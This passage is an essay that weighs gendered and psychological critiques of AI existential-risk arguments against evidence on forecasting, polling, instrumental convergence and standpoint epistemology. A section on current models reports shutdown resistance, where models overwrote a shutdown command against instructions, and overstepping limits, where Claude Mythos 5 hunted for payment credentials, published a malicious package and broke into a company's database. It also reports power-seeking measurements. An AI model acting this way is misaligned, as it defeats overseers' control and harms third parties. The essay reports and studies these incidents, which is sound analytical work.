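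AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, later did something close to that. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and some predictions apparently collected in a biased way, and added a few that were missing. In the revised collection of 65 predictions, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted arrival of AI was −0.017. A correlation of zero means that two quantities don't tend to rise or fall together, and −1 means that one falls at a constant rate as the other rises. Under the Maes-Garreau law, the figure should be close to −1, because a thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty should say that AI is fifty years away, and a sixty-year-old should say twenty.

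A weaker version of the law is that hope may lead people to expect AI at some point in their lives, though not at the very end. Neither test counts for much against this version, since a forecaster who always said "twenty years" would be predicting AI within most people's lifetimes, whatever their age. AI Impacts thinks Kelly's own small search supports no more than this version. It also suggests testing for wishful thinking by asking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it soon. It adds that the law may hold for predictions about copying minds into computers, which would save a person from death more directly than AI would.

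Armstrong and Sotala also considered a less flattering motive. A forecaster who says that AI is about twenty years away gets credit for working on something important, and nobody can prove him wrong before he retires. In their paper, 34 of the 95 predictions fall between 16 and 25 years ahead, which they regard as weak evidence that forecasters favour that range. It is even weaker evidence of why they favour it. A researcher of sixty could safely name a nearer date than a researcher of thirty, because he will retire sooner. The near-zero correlation between forecasters' ages and their predictions gives no sign that older forecasters do this.

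Armstrong and Sotala's paper also concluded that experts' forecasts look just like non-experts', a claim people often repeat. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The mistake affected the comparison between experts and non-experts, not the test of lifespans.

The revised collection gives some support to people who distrust the most vocal forecasters. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people who had not volunteered their opinions. In about half of the comparisons, the survey dates were later by roughly a decade. The median public prediction by AI researchers was 2051, against 2062 in one set of interviews. We would expect this if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. A critic can therefore argue, without speculating about any individual's motives,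 that the forecasters the public hears from are not typical.

### Who fears superintelligence?

Cave suggests that people outside the elite "might be less concerned" about superintelligence, which is one of the few claims in gendered critiques that a pollster could check. If he is right, polls should show that women worry less about it than men do.

Surveys of general attitudes to AI find the opposite. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) covers American adults' views of the next twenty years, and Digital Watch's *Women see AI as more harmful across life settings* reports a similar result from an August 2023 survey. The results in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) are more mixed. Women made up 54% of the 232 respondents who believed that AI is a big risk to society, 51% of the 1,400 who saw a risk to human agency, and 46% of the 676 who saw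 a risk of bias. But a woman can dislike AI for its effects on job applicants without expecting it to wipe out humanity. The gap seems to disappear when people are asked about extinction. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. One early summary, which compared the groups by eye and ran no statistical tests, found no meaningful difference between men and women. It also noted that Black respondents seemed somewhat more concerned than white ones, the reverse of what Cave would expect.

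These figures are evidence against a simple reading of Cave, but they do not refute him. His explanation applies to people whose standing depends on being thought clever, and most men are not in that position. Fear among a few thousand professors and executives could easily be missed in an average over all men.

Another difficulty is that "concerned" can mean either believing in a danger or being preoccupied by it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. If people outside the elite accept the danger but worry more about the rent, Cave is right that they are less preoccupied by it. But there would then be no difference in belief for him to explain, and the fear could not be something that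 only the privileged imagine.

Older research on risk also counts against Cave's suggestion. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white men in the United States rated a wide range of environmental and health hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. Much of the effect came from about a third of the white men, who gave especially low ratings and tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than everyone else. In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues traced the effect to men with hierarchical and individualistic values. They argued that people play down a danger when taking it seriously would threaten the activities that give them status.

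On that theory, men who build AI or invest in it should fear it least. Cave could answer that superintelligence is a special case because it threatens the standing of clever men directly, whereas a warning about pesticides threatens only their livelihoods. That is a fair answer, but it means the same men face two threats, that AI will rival them and that regulators will shut down their industry, and somebody would have to measure which they feel more strongly. Research on the white male effect does show that explanations by gender and values can be studied with ordinary surveys, though researchers have mostly used them to explain why men are calm about risks.

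AI researchers would be a better test than the public, since many of them do have a professional stake in being clever. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the results of a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. The 1,321 who answered one question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. These figures combine men and women, so they don't show whether men give higher estimates than women. Cave's case would be stronger if men were overrepresented in that minority relative to their share of the field, and remained so among researchers who knew the safety arguments equally well.

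Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion began. The question was worded slightly differently and more than two years had passed, but the main reason for the difference is probably that people who already worry about AI go to such events. Comparing the men and women in that audience might therefore reveal more about which men and women attend than about whether men or women in general are more afraid.

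### Arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) studies what people say about AI risk instead of who says it. The September 2026 version draws on eight years of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews whose guests have included many of the best-known people on both sides. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model settled the differences between their results. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

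The models then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. For these pairs, the models looked for the premises that clashed, and marked a clash as a root if it did not depend on another clash. Of the roots, 40% were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present or past facts, and 11% were about values.

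LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, and he thinks good AI systems could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and he argues that people get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

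These results describe podcast guests, and the thousands of pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Truong and colleagues account for this repetition in their margins of error. They also cite a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months. That project also found that the disagreement came from causal models and forecasts.

Truong and colleagues make no claim about the speakers' motives. They assume that a guest is trying to be coherent, but say explicitly that he need not be sincere. A man whose real worry is his own status could still talk for three hours about how quickly machines will improve, and the models would record only what he said about machines. The study therefore can't rule out status anxiety, but it does show that anyone who answered these guests by discussing their psychology would fail to address most of the dispute.

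The study's appendix lists 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic lines of causal argument about existential risk. Exactly one, from a single unnamed guest, attributes the whole discourse to male status anxiety. The guest argues that prominent men in science have often been the smartest people around, so a smarter machine threatens their status and identity, and this threat leads them to call for the suppression of AI. The guest concludes that talk of existential risk reflects this anxiety rather than an objective assessment. Cave gives nearly the same account but does not draw that conclusion, and the account alone doesn't support it.

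Guests psychologized people who aren't worried about AI more often than people who are. Six argued that complacency, denial or motivated thinking keeps researchers and institutions from facing the danger. Two others said that a century of fiction about robots had taught the public to be afraid.

The appendix also reports how pessimism varied by type of guest across all AI topics combined. After adjustment for profession and episode date, the odds of a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were a little over half as high for female guests as for male guests. Cave would predict this direction, but Pew found the opposite among the public. The result doesn't settle the question, because the topics range from deepfakes to unemployment and Fridman's female guests are not a random sample of women. The difference from Pew's finding is a reason not to generalise from either group.

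Executives and engineers were also less pessimistic than academics once the analysis controlled for topic. That fits Yampolskiy's view of how money affects people in the industry better than Ng's, at least in what they say on a podcast.

### What a correlation would establish

Suppose somebody ran the ideal study and got the result the critics wanted. Men strongly attached to an ideal of mastery put the risk of extinction at 20% on average, and men who know just as much about AI but lack the attachment put it at 12%. A follow-up experiment with random assignment confirms that the attachment causes the difference.

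This would be a real finding, and defenders of AI risk arguments could no longer call the explanation a mere story. But masculinity would account for only eight of the twenty percentage points. Removing its influence would still leave a 12% probability of the end of humanity, which is alarming. Critics who look for a motive seldom ask how large its effect is, and a small effect can be real but make almost no difference to what anyone should believe.

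The study wouldn't show which group was mistaken. Former burglars probably rate houses as easier to break into than other people do. A survey could easily detect the difference, and their past explains it, but they are probably right. Similarly, men who have spent their lives competing for control might exaggerate how much a machine would seek it, or they might understand better than most people how a capable agent behaves when something stands in its way. The correlation would be the same either way. To undercut the men's estimates, a critic also needs a reason to think that their attachment to control makes them less accurate.

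The most direct test is to compare forecasts with what happens. Researchers could ask men who are attached to mastery, and people who are not, to predict events a year or two ahead, such as how many companies will report that an AI system broke out of a test, and then score the predictions. If the men attached to mastery regularly predicted more trouble than occurred, and the others did not, that would be good evidence that the trait pushes their estimates too high. The same bias might not affect their forecasts of extinction, though, and those can't be tested this way because nobody would be alive to score a correct one.

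Armstrong and Sotala apply research on expert judgment to forecasts of when AI will arrive. Experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict the arrival of human-level AI get almost no such feedback. People who estimate the risk of extinction have the same problem. This lack of feedback is a reason to doubt precise figures that doesn't depend on anyone's sex or wishes, and it applies to LeCun's zero as much as to Yampolskiy's 99%.

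## Can a gendered critique be restated as a claim about a premise?

Anyone can check the premises of an argument that predicts human extinction, even though the forecast itself can't be scored. A remark about the people who make the argument can help if it points to a premise they have taken for granted.

The best-known example comes from Steven Pinker, who wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He said that people who tell such stories assume extremely intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. He traced human megalomania to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate", and saw no reason to expect it in every intelligent system. He also found it telling that many "techno-prophets"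 never consider that AI might develop "along female lines". Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes the rest of that sentence, where Pinker describes such an AI as able to solve problems but with "no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization".

### The premise and the projection

Pinker claims that high intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that people who write AI dystopias assume it does. He attributes this assumption to the projection of a male psychology. His explanation has the same weakness Alexander found in Chiang's, which is that such likenesses are too easy to find. But a reader can reject the explanation and keep the claim about intelligence, because its truth does not depend on who writes AI dystopias.

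Pinker argues for that claim at more length in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He says that people who fear a smarter machine confuse intelligence, which finds the means to a goal, with motivation, which supplies the goal. They reason that humans have exterminated less intelligent animals and technologically advanced societies have enslaved less advanced ones, so a smarter machine would do the same to us. Pinker answers that in humans intelligence comes with a drive to dominate because natural selection is competitive and favored ancestors who dominated their rivals, but that engineers could build intelligence without that drive.

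Most defenders of AI risk arguments agree with Pinker that being intelligent doesn't make a machine want to rule us. They call this the orthogonality thesis, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) states roughly as the claim that intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to final goals. Pinker has noticed the agreement, and calls the name a fancy way of referring to a distinction David Hume made. But the thesis also takes away a reason for optimism, because it implies that being intelligent doesn't make a machine care about us either.

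The disagreement is over whether a machine would need a wish to dominate in order to be dangerous.

### Why a chess robot would want money

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that it would not, seven years before Pinker's remark. In a 2008 conference talk, posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he warned that even a chess robot could be harmful. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that a robot whose goal is to play good chess will play none if somebody turns it off, so it should try to prevent that. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he added that the robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will try to acquire both.

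The robot needs no feelings about power to reach these conclusions. It has a goal, knows that staying switched on makes success more likely, and can act to stay on. It will resist being switched off unless it also cares about something that weighs against resisting. The same is true for almost any goal other than chess. Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence, and concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means because they are useful for so many goals.

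Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made this argument to Pinker on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Russell said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed that a will to dominance was the problem, and he called that version of the risk argument a straw man.

Pinker repeated the charge two years later in a debate on the blog of Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, where he warned against imagining that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, answered that a dangerous AI would need only a vision of the world that differs from ours and the power to carry it out. He wrote that humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, and that only a minority of these extinctions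 involved a lust to dominate the animals. More often the species were in the way, or people didn't care enough to protect them. A commenter, John Lawrence Aspden, added that an altruist who wanted to end world poverty would find it much easier as the unchallengeable dictator of the world, even if they didn't care about being dictator.

Pinker's objection therefore works against anyone who reasons from the conquistadors to the machines, but not against the paper-clip story.

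### Bees, brakes and the colour of the sky

Pinker knew the argument about survival as a subgoal and told Russell that it was fallacious. He gave two counterexamples: his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet, and a bee gives up its life when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony. The iPhone is a poor counterexample because it makes no plans. The bee is a better one, but it fits Omohundro's reasoning that an agent that values survival only as a means will give it up when dying serves its goal better. The bee does refute the claim that an intelligent system must preserve itself at all costs.

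Pinker's stronger objection to the paper-clip story is that its machine pursues a single goal and ignores every side effect. Even car designers care about more than speed, so they also install brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. He thinks such a machine would be unintelligent, because balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself, and engineers could not forget to add them.

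Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. However many goals people give a machine, they combine into a single ranking of possible futures, and the danger comes from what the ranking omits. Nobody lists the colour of the sky as something humans value, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell added that an optimizer will typically push whatever people left out to an extreme, because that helps it do better on the goals they listed.

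Suppose a machine that runs a dam balances electricity output, flood safety and low costs, but nobody gave it the goal of protecting fish. If letting the river below the dam run dry every night would produce 0.1% more electricity without increasing flood risk or costs, the machine would do it and kill the fish, even though it balances three goals instead of pursuing one.

Pinker could reply that an intelligent machine would know that people want the fish alive. But his own distinction between being smart and wanting something weakens this reply, because a machine can understand what people want and still not want it. He needs another reason to think that engineers will get the machine's goals right, and the one he gives is that they test their products before handing over control.

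Russell was not reassured. He said Intel had tested the multiplication circuit of its Pentium chip with billions of examples and still missed a bug. He also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, who had said that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

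Pinker also doubts that superintelligence is possible. In a second debate, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), he compared it to Superman's powers, which anyone can define but no real body has. Aaronson asked whether a tool that does everything important better than we can is still just a tool. If Pinker's doubt is correct, the AI risk argument fails at a much earlier step, and it hardly matters whether machines would want to dominate.

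Russell told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because he expected early warnings. He was defending a premise, which he could do without being sure of the conclusion.

### Would it rob a bank?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that defenders of the AI risk argument need a much stronger premise than the one Omohundro and Bostrom argued for. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that power would help agents with many different goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. For the AI risk argument to work, a machine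 would have to care so little about people that it would accept their disempowerment in order to gain power.

This suggests that Pinker's remark is better restated as a claim that the argument rests on a questionable assumption, that whoever can take control will take it, however much that harms everyone else. A critic might well call this an alpha-male assumption, and Cave's history suggests why it comes easily to a culture that has long treated the clever as natural rulers. Thorstad found the gap without mentioning men, by comparing what the argument needs with what its defenders have shown.

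Mathematical proofs have not closed the gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises the best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and prove that in many environments the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to situations with more power. Thorstad objects that an AI's goals are not random, since it learns them in training. He compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her, which isn't a matter of luck even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. He also points out that power in Turner's sense would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

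Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the thesis that agents tend to seek power. But he proves that nobody can always tell which of two options gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. With four possible outcomes, the example in his proof offers the agent two options:

- One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
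- The other option lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should rule out the fourth. It is then certain to get an outcome it likes, whereas raising the chance of one liked outcome to 1/2 would give it only a 5/6 chance of getting one it likes. An agent that likes just one outcome should raise the chance of that outcome to 1/2, because ruling out one of the others would leave it at 1/3. Neither option is more powerful for both agents, so the general tendency to seek power doesn't predict which they will choose.

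This difficulty mostly disappears when absolute or nearly absolute power is available. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well whatever its goals were, so most agents would find that power tempting unless they had to sacrifice a great deal to get it or could already expect to get most of what they wanted. If no AI can hope for that much power, because many powerful agents keep one another in check, then instrumental convergence predicts relatively little. So how much Pinker should worry depends partly on whether one system could get far ahead of all the others, which he can't learn from an essay on the male psyche.

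### What current models have done

Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to misread their instructions as badly as the paper-clip machine does. Using an example from Russell, he asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The answer was that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

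A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it would act. Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a business evaluation after calling it unethical.

Researchers have therefore looked at behaviour as well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were told to shut themselves down while solving maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested leading models for power-seeking and found it in 1.82% of tasks on a simple count. After the scores were calibrated, 40 cases remained across all the models. The researchers also told one model to seek power, and their method readily detected it, so the low rate probably isn't due to a failure of detection. The result counts against any claim that today's models seek power whenever they can, but even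 a low rate could produce many cases in a system that performs millions of tasks.

The most detailed evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

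In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

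Mythos 5 sought money for a phone number, much as Omohundro's chess robot sought money for tutors. Anthropic attributed the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Pinker was right that an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone, but Mythos 5 did real damage without any sign of that desire. This evidence is about what a model did, so it bears on the premise regardless of who predicted it. Anthropic also says that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, which is a reason to doubt Pinker's confidence in testing.

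The incidents don't show that a more capable model would try to disempower humanity. In the exercise, the model had instructions to attack a computer and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Mythos 5 also said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic doubts that this fully explains its behaviour, because clearer evidence of real harm did not meaningfully change what it did. The model did stop when the evidence was unambiguous. A phone number is also far short of control of the planet, and Thorstad says nobody has closed that gap.

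It is unclear whether training can remove the danger. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still a high rate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising power-seeking wherever people see it could teach a model to seek power discreetly, because power-seeking often leads to results that earn rewards.

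### What the remark about men still adds

Pinker's suspicion about alpha males may have been a good way to find the premise. People rarely notice an assumption they share, and a critic who suspects that male authors take rivalry for granted knows where to look. Taking rivalry for granted does lead to a mistake in popular stories about robots. Omohundro's argument doesn't contain that mistake, but Pinker's question of why a machine would want to take over is still worth asking about it, because a machine could find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. The answer to that question depends on facts about machines, so the critic no longer needs the word "alpha-male".

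The remark also introduces its own stereotype. If an AI that developed along female lines would have no desire to dominate, then presumably women have none. Pinker himself says in Social Science Space's *In Conversation With… Steven Pinker* that any sex differences are differences between the averages of two overlapping populations, so nobody should prejudge an individual. Catherine the Great, for example, overthrew her husband and ruled Russia for 34 years. Her case doesn't refute a claim about averages, but an AI would also be an individual system, and it has no sex from which to guess its desires.

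The contrast between male and female also doesn't follow from Pinker's argument about evolution. Natural selection shaped women's brains as well as men's, so if a machine has no reason to inherit male ambition, it has no reason to inherit female restraint either. The self-sacrificing bee he mentions is female, but so is the young queen that stings her rivals to death. Language models might pick up human motives from the writing they learn from, but both sexes wrote that text. Researchers would have to find out which motives, if any, the models had absorbed.

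The stereotype could also make people feel safer than they are. A machine that wanted only to look after children could not do so if someone switched it off, so it would have the same reason to resist as the chess robot. Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts has this problem, since mothers usually resist being separated from their children.

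## What does standpoint epistemology reply?

A critic may find a weak premise in an AI risk argument by suspecting that its male authors took rivalry for granted. People who raise the psychologizing objection add that anyone can then test the premise, so it no longer matters who found it. Standpoint epistemologists, most of them feminist philosophers and social scientists, study how people's social positions affect what they know. They reply that it does matter who looks for premises and proposes hypotheses, because people can only test ideas that somebody has thought of. Both the critics who make gendered critiques of AI risk arguments and the men they criticise can use parts of this theory.

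### Masters, slaves and housework

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces standpoint theory to Hegel, who thought that a slave can understand oppression better than his master. Marx, Engels and later Georg Lukács made a similar claim about workers and the owners of capital, and feminist scholars extended it to women from the 1970s on. One reason for the claim is that subordinates have to understand their superiors to get by, while superiors don't need to understand their subordinates. For example, Māori people in New Zealand had to learn English to survive colonisation, but the colonists could manage without learning Māori.

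The political theorist Nancy Hartsock looked for the advantage in women's traditional work. She quotes a passage from Marilyn French's novel *The Women's Room* in which Mira washes a toilet that three males use. Mira decides that such work keeps women in touch with necessity and makes them saner than men, who have absurd schemes. As an explanation of men's ideas, Mira's view is no better than Mrs Bulver's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, Hartsock herself holds that people who tend to everyone in a household can see better than others which needs go unmet.

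The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins writes about the "outsider within". A Black woman who teaches at a university, for example, is an insider by profession and an outsider by race and sex, so she may notice assumptions her colleagues share. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, calls the pretence of seeing the world from nowhere in particular "the God Trick". She also rejects relativism, and asks people to admit where they are looking from and take responsibility for what they report.

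The philosopher Sandra Harding turned these ideas into advice for researchers, which she calls "strong objectivity". Ordinary methods are good at catching one scientist's bias but easily miss a bias that everyone in the field shares. Harding therefore asks researchers to examine themselves as critically as their subjects, and to begin their questions from the lives of marginalised people. She expects this to produce "less partial and distorted" accounts of everybody's lives, including men's.

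Alison Wylie, a philosopher who works on archaeology, defends a cautious version of standpoint epistemology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she reports that feminist epistemologists now agree that no standpoint is automatically privileged. On her view, an outsider's position sometimes helps with a particular problem, and researchers have to find out when. She and Lynn Hankinson Nelson describe archaeologists who paid attention to gender when they studied netting, basketry and skeletons. Their work widened the evidence in the field and led to the re-examination of established hypotheses.

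### Three theses and a restaurant bill

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides standpoint epistemology into three theses. One is that knowledge is socially situated, so people's social positions affect what they experience and therefore what they know. In an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot, a woman who walks up to a building sees an entrance, while a woman in a wheelchair sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. Another is that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on their position, not automatically by occupying it. The most controversial is that some positions give people an advantage on some questions.

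The thesis of situated knowledge is easy to accept, but it can't be used to decide who is right when people disagree. The achievement thesis rules out the crudest use of the theory, since it implies that a woman who scoffs at AI risk does not speak from a feminist standpoint merely by being a woman, and that a man can reach one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology*, Harding's examples of reaching a standpoint from outside the group are Hegel, who reasoned from the slave's standpoint without being a slave, and Marx, who did the same for workers.

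Toole explains advantage with two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. If they have been right equally often, neither has an advantage. If one has drunk too much wine, or hasn't looked at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. In general, someone has an advantage on a question if she has more evidence than other people or is better at using it. A person who often encounters sexism usually has more evidence about how it works.

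Toole distinguishes this advantage from the further benefit of a standpoint, which people gain through consciousness-raising. They meet to compare their experiences, look for patterns and develop concepts to describe them. Her example is colorism, discrimination based on shade of skin. People who have the concept are more likely to notice that magazines put light-skinned Black actresses on their covers more often than dark-skinned ones. Toole likens consciousness-raising to a doctor's training.

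The comparison with medicine is incomplete, because training can also teach people to make mistakes. Astrologers, for example, learn special concepts that lead them to see patterns other people don't. We trust doctors' training partly because we can see whether patients recover, and we can trust the claim about magazines because anybody can count the covers. Toole writes that consciousness-raising is necessary and sufficient for the superior kind of knowledge, but without an outside check it may only give people a shared way of seeing things. Believers in AI risk have the same problem. They also meet in groups and share concepts, such as instrumental convergence, that direct their attention to things outsiders overlook, and nobody can yet check their main forecast.

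### The best of the available rivals

Kathleen Okruhlik, a philosopher of science, gives the strongest reply to the charge that feminist critics commit the genetic fallacy. Philosophers who make the charge usually say that it doesn't matter if a scientist gets a hypothesis from tea leaves, because testing will filter out the bad ones. In *Gender and the Biological Sciences* (1994), Okruhlik grants for the sake of argument that scientists test their hypotheses perfectly. But they always compare a hypothesis with the rivals that somebody has proposed, not with nature alone or with every possible rival. If men in a deeply sexist culture proposed all of them, even a perfect test can only select "the best of the sexist rivals".

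Most of her examples come from biology. Biologists long described the egg as waiting passively while the sperm burrowed in. Electron microscopes later showed that the egg grows small projections that clasp the sperm and draw it in. Photographs of sea urchins had shown these projections in 1895, but researchers largely ignored them. In anthropology, scholars who believed that men's hunting drove human evolution focused on stone tools. Others later suggested that women's gathering supplied up to 80% of the diet in so-called hunter-gatherer societies, and that the earliest tools might have been sticks and reeds for digging and carrying food.

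Background assumptions also affect which experiments people run. The primatologist Carpenter wanted to know what kept order among rhesus monkeys, so he removed the dominant males and watched. He never tried removing other monkeys instead. Okruhlik thinks the newer accounts of eggs and tools were useful even if they are wrong, because people tend to notice an assumption only when they meet a rival theory that doesn't make it.

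An invented example shows how much overlooking a hypothesis can matter. Archaeologists want to know what early people used a certain kind of tool for. Given all the evidence, the probabilities should be 0.5 for hunting, 0.3 for fighting and 0.2 for gathering. If nobody has thought of gathering, the archaeologists will divide all their confidence between hunting and fighting in the ratio of 5 to 3, giving 0.625 and 0.375. When somebody proposes gathering, the probability of hunting falls to 0.5. Hunting is still the most probable use, so the archaeologists were too confident but had not picked the wrong hypothesis.

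More testing can make them even more overconfident. Suppose they find a pattern of wear on one of the tools. The pattern had a probability of 0.4 if people used such tools for hunting, 0.2 if for fighting and 0.8 if for gathering. Later they find the same pattern on another tool, and the two finds are independent.

| | Hunting, if nobody has proposed gathering | Hunting, compared with both rivals | Gathering, compared with both rivals |
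|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finds | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After one find | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| After two finds | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Archaeologists who have never considered gathering are now 87% sure of hunting, although gathering is the better hypothesis. Okruhlik describes this effect without numbers when she says that the best of the sexist theories will look better confirmed after each test. The evidence against hunting, however, is the wear on the tools. The sex of the archaeologists may explain why nobody had thought of gathering, but it gives no further reason to reject hunting.

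Archaeologists could reserve some probability for hypotheses that nobody has proposed. That would make them less overconfident, but it wouldn't help them interpret the wear, because they can't work out what an unknown hypothesis predicts.

*Biology and Society*, a 1998 review in the journal *Dialogue*, grants that Okruhlik's argument is partly right but raises two doubts. Her examples may not be typical of science, because they often come from subjects where the evidence was thin and people knew they were speculating. Scientists also revise their theories when they run into problems, and this may correct an initial bias. The reviewer admits that cases where correction failed would be hard to find, since we know about Okruhlik's cases only because it worked. A theory whose bias was never corrected would look like any other well-supported theory.

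Neither doubt is much comfort to someone making forecasts about superintelligence, because the subject is highly speculative and there is little feedback to correct a bad theory. If a narrow group has proposed most of the accounts of where AI is heading, some plausible accounts may well be missing. Kielos-Marçal's complaint that a patriarchal imagination offers only the roles of servant and master works better as a claim about missing accounts than as a diagnosis of Musk.

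However, a possibility that forecasters have missed could raise the risk rather than lower it. Suppose the probability that a power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe should be 0.5, and the probability that people keep AI under control should be 0.3. A forecaster who considers only these two possibilities, and divides all his credence between them in that proportion, will put the risk at 0.625. If the possibility he missed is that advanced AI turns out to be harmless without any control, the risk is really 0.5. If he missed the possibility that people gradually hand over decisions to obedient machines and can never take them back, the risk is 0.7. So a critic who shows that the forecasters are a narrow group has given a reason to hold their estimate less firmly, but not yet a reason to lower it.

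Okruhlik's remedy is to bring more kinds of people into research. She says this does "not precisely" make her a standpoint epistemologist, because she attributes the advantage to a community that includes women's standpoints along with others, and not to individual women. She also denies that her argument requires women to have a different psychology. Men could have proposed the same hypotheses, she says, but it was no accident that some of them appeared when women were gaining political power and entering the sciences. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, agrees that science needs people from different positions and with different values, but argues that institutions must also ensure that newcomers get a fair hearing.

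### Haack on politicised inquiry

Susan Haack, a philosopher who calls herself a feminist of an older and more modest kind, thinks the whole project is misconceived. In *Knowledge and Propaganda*, Haack (1993) compares the phrase "feminist epistemology" to "Republican epistemology". She fears that the label encourages people to politicise inquiry. In her view, people who sincerely want the truth inquire better than "sham reasoners" who have chosen their conclusion in advance.

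Haack also draws a different lesson from the history of sexist science. She argues in Partisan Review that if politics led scientists to accept bad theories, that looks like a reason to keep politics out of science. Haack thinks that when the evidence does not favour one theory over another, scientists should suspend judgement until they have more evidence, rather than pick the theory that suits their politics. She accepts that scientists may never be entirely free of prejudice. But it doesn't follow that prejudice should be allowed to decide between theories, just as science is still worth improving even though it can't be made perfect.

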